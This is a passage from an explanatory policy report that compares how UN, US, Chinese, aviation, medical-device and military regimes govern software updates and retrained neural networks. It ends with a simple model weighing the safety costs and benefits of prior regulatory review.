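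UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, deals with software changes mainly by regulating the manufacturer's procedures. The manufacturer must have a software update management system, a documented way of identifying each version, checking that it suits the cars it is meant for, and working out what it affects. According to the text in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, an authority assesses this system and issues a certificate for up to three years, which it can withdraw if the manufacturer stops complying. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026) that the regulation is "audit based", so the agency's staff examine documents and interview people at the company.

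For each update, the maker itself first decides whether the change is significant by checking whether the approval documents need new entries, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether any changed function affects the car's approval. If the approval is affected, the maker must apply to the authority for an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it can release the update and record its reasoning. The record must also confirm that the update passed verification and validation, but the regulation does not specify how much testing is enough or require a staged release.

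The regulation also introduced the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. A car's R79SWIN, for example, identifies the software relevant to its steering approval under Regulation 79. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port, but the maker has to change it only when new software leads to an extended or new approval. If the maker retrains a neural network and concludes that the approval still holds, the number stays the same even if every weight has changed. To find out which files a car should contain, the inspector needs the maker's register, which lists the software versions for each number and hashes or similar data for checking them.

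It is not yet clear whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can see that register. Japan has raised the question, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a maker's management system and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. It proposed that the same authority do both. The UK replied that this would have huge consequences for makers that use several authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

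Regulation 156 also requires a car to restore its previous software or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. This doesn't protect against faulty software that installs correctly. The Waymo release running on the cars that drove past school buses would have met the requirement, because it installed successfully.

### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two closely matched sets of rules on automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. Only one set has completed the adoption process, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the two sets the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

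*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Members are expected to start writing all or part of such a regulation into their own law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members that find they cannot do so must explain why in writing.

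UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave those members six months to object. The regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object. The objection period was still open in early December 2026, so the regulation was still a draft and nobody could yet hold an approval under it.

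Under these rules, an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" and be free from unreasonable risk. Makers need a company-wide safety management system and a safety case for the product. They must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. After release, they must notify authorities quickly of critical events and report periodically on wider trends. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), one of the group's chairs said the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks.

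This should work better for changing software than a fixed set of tests, which developers could learn to pass without making the car safer elsewhere. But it makes the threshold for re-examination very important. If version 13 changes one of the hundreds of claims in a safety case, someone has to decide whether the authority should read the case again. The drafting group has listed system updates and thresholds as future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that a guidance document could be ready for adoption in March 2027.

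GlobalAutoRegs also summarises meetings in October 2026 where other gaps came up. The UK listed requirements without matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement. Japan asked the group to consider whether end-to-end networks need their own rules, because it is hard to see how they reach a decision or to find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands proposed that authorities audit an "AI management system", meaning the company's procedures for data, training, testing and change control. Updated models would then not need re-approval.

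The Dutch proposal applies the logic of Regulation 156 to neural networks. It would save a lot of work, but it relies on good procedures producing good versions. The authority would know how the company trains its networks but might not have seen any evidence about the network now driving the cars.

### Self-certification and recall in the United States

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. No federal standard specifies how well an automated driving system must recognise a pedestrian, so a manufacturer has no standard against which to certify a new pedestrian detector. It can release the detector as an update without NHTSA's approval and without notifying the agency, as long as the update does not disable equipment that a standard requires.

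Federal control comes mostly after deployment. A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair them free of charge. The repair can be a software update. If the manufacturer disagrees that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. NHTSA's Standing General Order also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and the agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend this reporting with modifications.

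Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants these reports to include the miles driven with the system switched on, because crash counts alone cannot show how safe a system is. It also wants to know whether the car was outside its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed for) and whether a remote assistant was involved. Information about remote assistance would have been useful after the Austin school bus incident in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. The software version would be the most useful addition for judging updates, because without it nobody outside the company can compare one release with the next.

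Federal changes in 2026 have not introduced a process for approving updates. NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a gear-position display in driverless vehicles without manual controls, which it describes as part of a larger effort to adapt its rules to automation. On 31 July it began updating its voluntary guidance, and the new version may include chapters on safety cases, testing and improvements after deployment. The comment period is due to run until 31 July 2027.

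California has more control over where the cars may go. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to deploy driverless cars, and companies need its approval to expand into new areas or conditions. The department can also suspend or restrict a permit. It suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permit in October 2023 and barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. Since July 2026, a state law has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. But an ordinary software release generally doesn't need a new permit if the cars stay within the permitted roads and conditions. California can take cars off a road quickly, but it usually learns about a faulty version from how the cars behave, as the public does.

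### Filing and approval in China

China regulates updates according to what they change. A carmaker files an update with the industry ministry before sending it to cars. Under filing rules from 2022, the carmaker can then go ahead unless the update affects technical performance in areas such as safety or emissions, in which case the carmaker must submit test evidence. Updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above, where the car drives itself and the driver need not watch the road, require the ministry's approval.

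In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice that reinforced the filing duty and extended closer oversight to driver assistance, or Level 2, where the driver must supervise throughout. In March three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. In April the ministry told makers to stop testing and improving these functions through unapproved updates to customers' cars, according to Reuters.

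An update that repairs a safety defect also counts as a recall in China. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars because their highway assistance might not recognise or respond properly to some extreme situations, and fixed them with an over-the-air update.

Two Chinese national standards add technical requirements. GB 44496, on software updates, resembles UN Regulation 156 and has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. GB 44721 covers automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN group that the country's rules build on the global text but add more detail. A Chinese regulator may therefore have firmer test results to compare between versions than a European regulator working mainly from a safety case.

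### Changes to aircraft, medical devices and weapons

Aviation authorities had to classify design changes long before cars received over-the-air updates. In both Europe and the US, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, structural strength, reliability or any other characteristic that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. In Europe, a manufacturer with an approved design organisation can classify changes under procedures that EASA has accepted, and can approve minor ones itself. EASA normally has to approve major ones.

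Under EASA's guidance, a change to the code of software at the two most critical levels, A and B, is major unless it only varies a parameter within an already verified range. Retraining a network at these levels would almost certainly be a major change. Although retraining changes only the network's numerical parameters (its weights), nobody can verify the network for every combination of weights that retraining might produce.

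This classification depends on the software's role as well as the size of the change, which is sensible because a one-character edit can reverse a braking rule. The review can still miss mistakes. The A320's L104 software was approved under this system, and its flaw appeared only in flight. EASA then banned the version across the fleet with an emergency airworthiness directive.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different solution for medical devices. A maker can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan and submit the plan for review along with the device. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A plan has three parts:

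1. A description of the modifications that the maker expects to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results that a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and in combination.

Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans, and its maker plans to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. The plan might require each new version to detect at least 92% of strokes in an independent test set, with no more than 8% false alarms, and to do no worse than the old version for any age group. A version that passes can go to hospitals without a new application. The plan does not cover a version that fails, or one meant to detect tumours too.

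The FDA decides in advance which changes are acceptable and how the maker must test them, while Regulation 156 leaves most of the testing criteria to the maker. But such a plan depends on the quality of its tests, and a maker that keeps adjusting its network after failed tests needs new scans to test it on. A car's surroundings also vary more than a scanner's images, and its detector affects what the car does next, so a similar plan for driving would need closed-loop tests as well as tests on stored images.

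The January 2023 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires new testing of weapons when their hardware or software changes after the initial operational tests. Regression tests must show that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must also look for new operating states, such as a new mode for searching an area, and test each one. According to the Congressional Research Service, a change in operating state that results from machine learning also requires retesting.

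Some autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and fielding. The officials must review a weapon again if changes to its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings fundamentally alter what they approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The concept of operating states works better for hand-written software than for a learned target recogniser. Retraining might leave a weapon's states of searching, tracking and attacking unchanged, along with the rules for moving between them. But if the retrained network mistakes a tractor for a tank, the weapon will move from tracking to attacking when it should not. Testers have to compare what triggers each change of state, as well as the list of states.

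The following table compares the six regimes:

| Regime | Who decides whether a change is significant? | What must the maker show before release? | What must it report afterwards? | Who can stop or reverse an update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN type approval | The maker, subject to audit | Its own tests; evidence to the authority if the approval is affected | Critical events and trends, under draft Regulation 185 | The authority, by withdrawing approval; national regulators, by recall |
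| US cars | The maker | Nothing to NHTSA | Certain crashes, and defects within five working days | NHTSA, by recall; California, by restricting permits |
| China | The maker classifies, and the ministry checks | A filing, with test evidence or approval for more serious changes | Accidents and defects | The ministry and the market regulator |
| EU aviation | The maker, under procedures EASA accepts | That the changed design meets the airworthiness rules | Possible unsafe conditions, within 72 hours | EASA, by airworthiness directive |
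| FDA plan | The FDA, in advance | Results that meet the plan's criteria | Deaths and serious injuries, normally within 30 days | The FDA, by recall |
| Directive 3000.09 | The military, with senior officials for fundamental changes | Regression tests and tests of new operating states | No public report | The Defense Department |

### One retrained detector under three regimes

Suppose a company finds that its automated cars sometimes detect people in wheelchairs too late. It adds 20,000 images of wheelchair users to its training data and retrains the pedestrian detector. It doesn't change the cameras, the computer, or where and how fast the cars may drive themselves.

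If UN Regulation 185 enters into force and the cars are approved under it, the company begins with the questions in Regulation 156. The detector is part of an approved system, and retraining could change its response to any pedestrian, so it would be hard to argue that the old test results still cover the car. The company should therefore seek an extension of the approval before releasing the update. The authority could accept the company's evidence or ask a technical service for a new test report, and the RXSWIN would change if the approval were extended. This is prior approval, but it depends on the company answering the questions honestly. If the company decided that the approval was unaffected, it could release the update with only an internal record, which the authority might not look at until its next audit.

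In China, a company needs the ministry's approval to update the detector if it is part of a Level 3 system. If the same network only supports a driver who must watch the road, the company would normally file the update with its test evidence and then release it, which is closer to notice than to approval.

In the US, the same retrained software can go out as a routine release or as a recall remedy, depending on how the company judges the old version. The company can send a routine release without getting federal approval or notifying the federal government. If it determines that the late detections are a safety defect, it has to file a recall, but it can send the update without waiting for NHTSA. Waymo, for example, finished installing its school bus hotfix more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

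| | UN type approval | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | Prior approval, if the company finds its approval affected | Prior approval at Level 3 or above | Neither, unless the company finds a defect |
| If the old version had a safety defect | Approval as above, plus any national recall duty | Approval as above, plus a recall filing | Notice within five working days, but no approval |

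None of the three regimes directly requires makers to show whether the new detector has become worse at anything. A European authority or the Chinese ministry could request a count of negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. But a maker could report that detection of wheelchair users rose from 90% to 98% and leave out that detection of cyclists fell. Any of these regimes could easily add a requirement that, for retrained components, makers report both versions' results separately for each kind of road user.

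### Should a safety update wait?

Carmakers mainly argue that prior approval delays improvements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the US, supported the global regulation but opposed any requirement for NHTSA to review safety cases before deployment. It objects that the text sets no deadline for a review and provides no appeal, and it believes no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the text calls for. It adds that extensive paperwork can freeze specifications and slow companies that continuously improve their systems. It would prefer NHTSA to audit documents and focus on monitoring and enforcement after release.

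Recent cases give this argument some support. Waymo updated every affected car within 13 days of the utility pole crash in Phoenix, and Tesla began correcting its false-braking fault two days after releasing the software that caused it. A month-long review would have left known defects on the road for longer. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, though partly because its problems were so serious.

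Consumer Reports is more worried about trusting the developer. It argues that without independent assessment, a safety case becomes a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It wants NHTSA to evaluate the claims or require independent experts to do so. In its December 2024 survey, 68% of US adults thought safety standards should be stricter for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones. The survey is evidence of what the public wants, but it does not show that outside review would catch bad releases.

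The school bus release is a better argument for this side. Waymo had safety committees, simulation and a staged release, and the faulty version still reached most of its fleet before anyone noticed. The Alliance itself points out that regulating a company's processes does not set a minimum level of safety. That objection was aimed at the new UN rules, but it applies equally to a system that relies on the company's processes without any outside check.

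Prior approval also lets bad versions through. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the 737 MAX with its dangerous flight-control function, and L104 reached thousands of aircraft. An outside reviewer would probably have struggled to find the school bus fault too. A reviewer who reads the maker's analysis is likely to miss whatever the maker did not think of.

A simple model shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose a good update prevents r crashes a week across the fleet, and review delays it by D weeks. A share b of updates are bad. Each bad one adds s crashes a week for T weeks before the company removes it, and review catches a fraction g of them. Review then prevents more crashes than it causes if

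b × g × s × T > (1 − b) × r × D.

Suppose 2% of updates are bad, each bad update adds five crashes a week for eight weeks, and review catches half of the bad updates. Review then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 5 × 8 = 0.4 crashes per update. If a good update prevents one crash every ten weeks, the delay from an eight-week review allows an average of 0.98 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.78 crashes that good updates would have prevented, so the review does more harm than good. A two-week review allows only 0.2 and is worthwhile. The break-even point is about four weeks.

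For an urgent repair that would prevent two crashes a week, even a two-week review would result in 3.9 more crashes. But the company can often reduce the danger while it waits. If it keeps the cars away from 95% of the dangerous situations, the defect causes only 0.1 crashes a week, and the two-week review is worthwhile again. Waymo similarly tightened its operating limits on the day of the flooded-road incident. Regulators should therefore let companies impose such limits without review, even if regulators want to examine the new software before the limits are lifted.

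These numbers are invented, and the most important one, the share of bad updates that review catches, is also the hardest to find. Regulators could estimate it by giving reviewers past updates, some with known faults, and counting how many of the faulty ones they would have stopped. Until then, short reviews of changes that expand what a machine may do or retrain a safety-critical network are easier to justify than long reviews of every release. If a maker retrains the same component repeatedly, an FDA-style plan could shorten the wait further, because the regulator would already have agreed to the tests.
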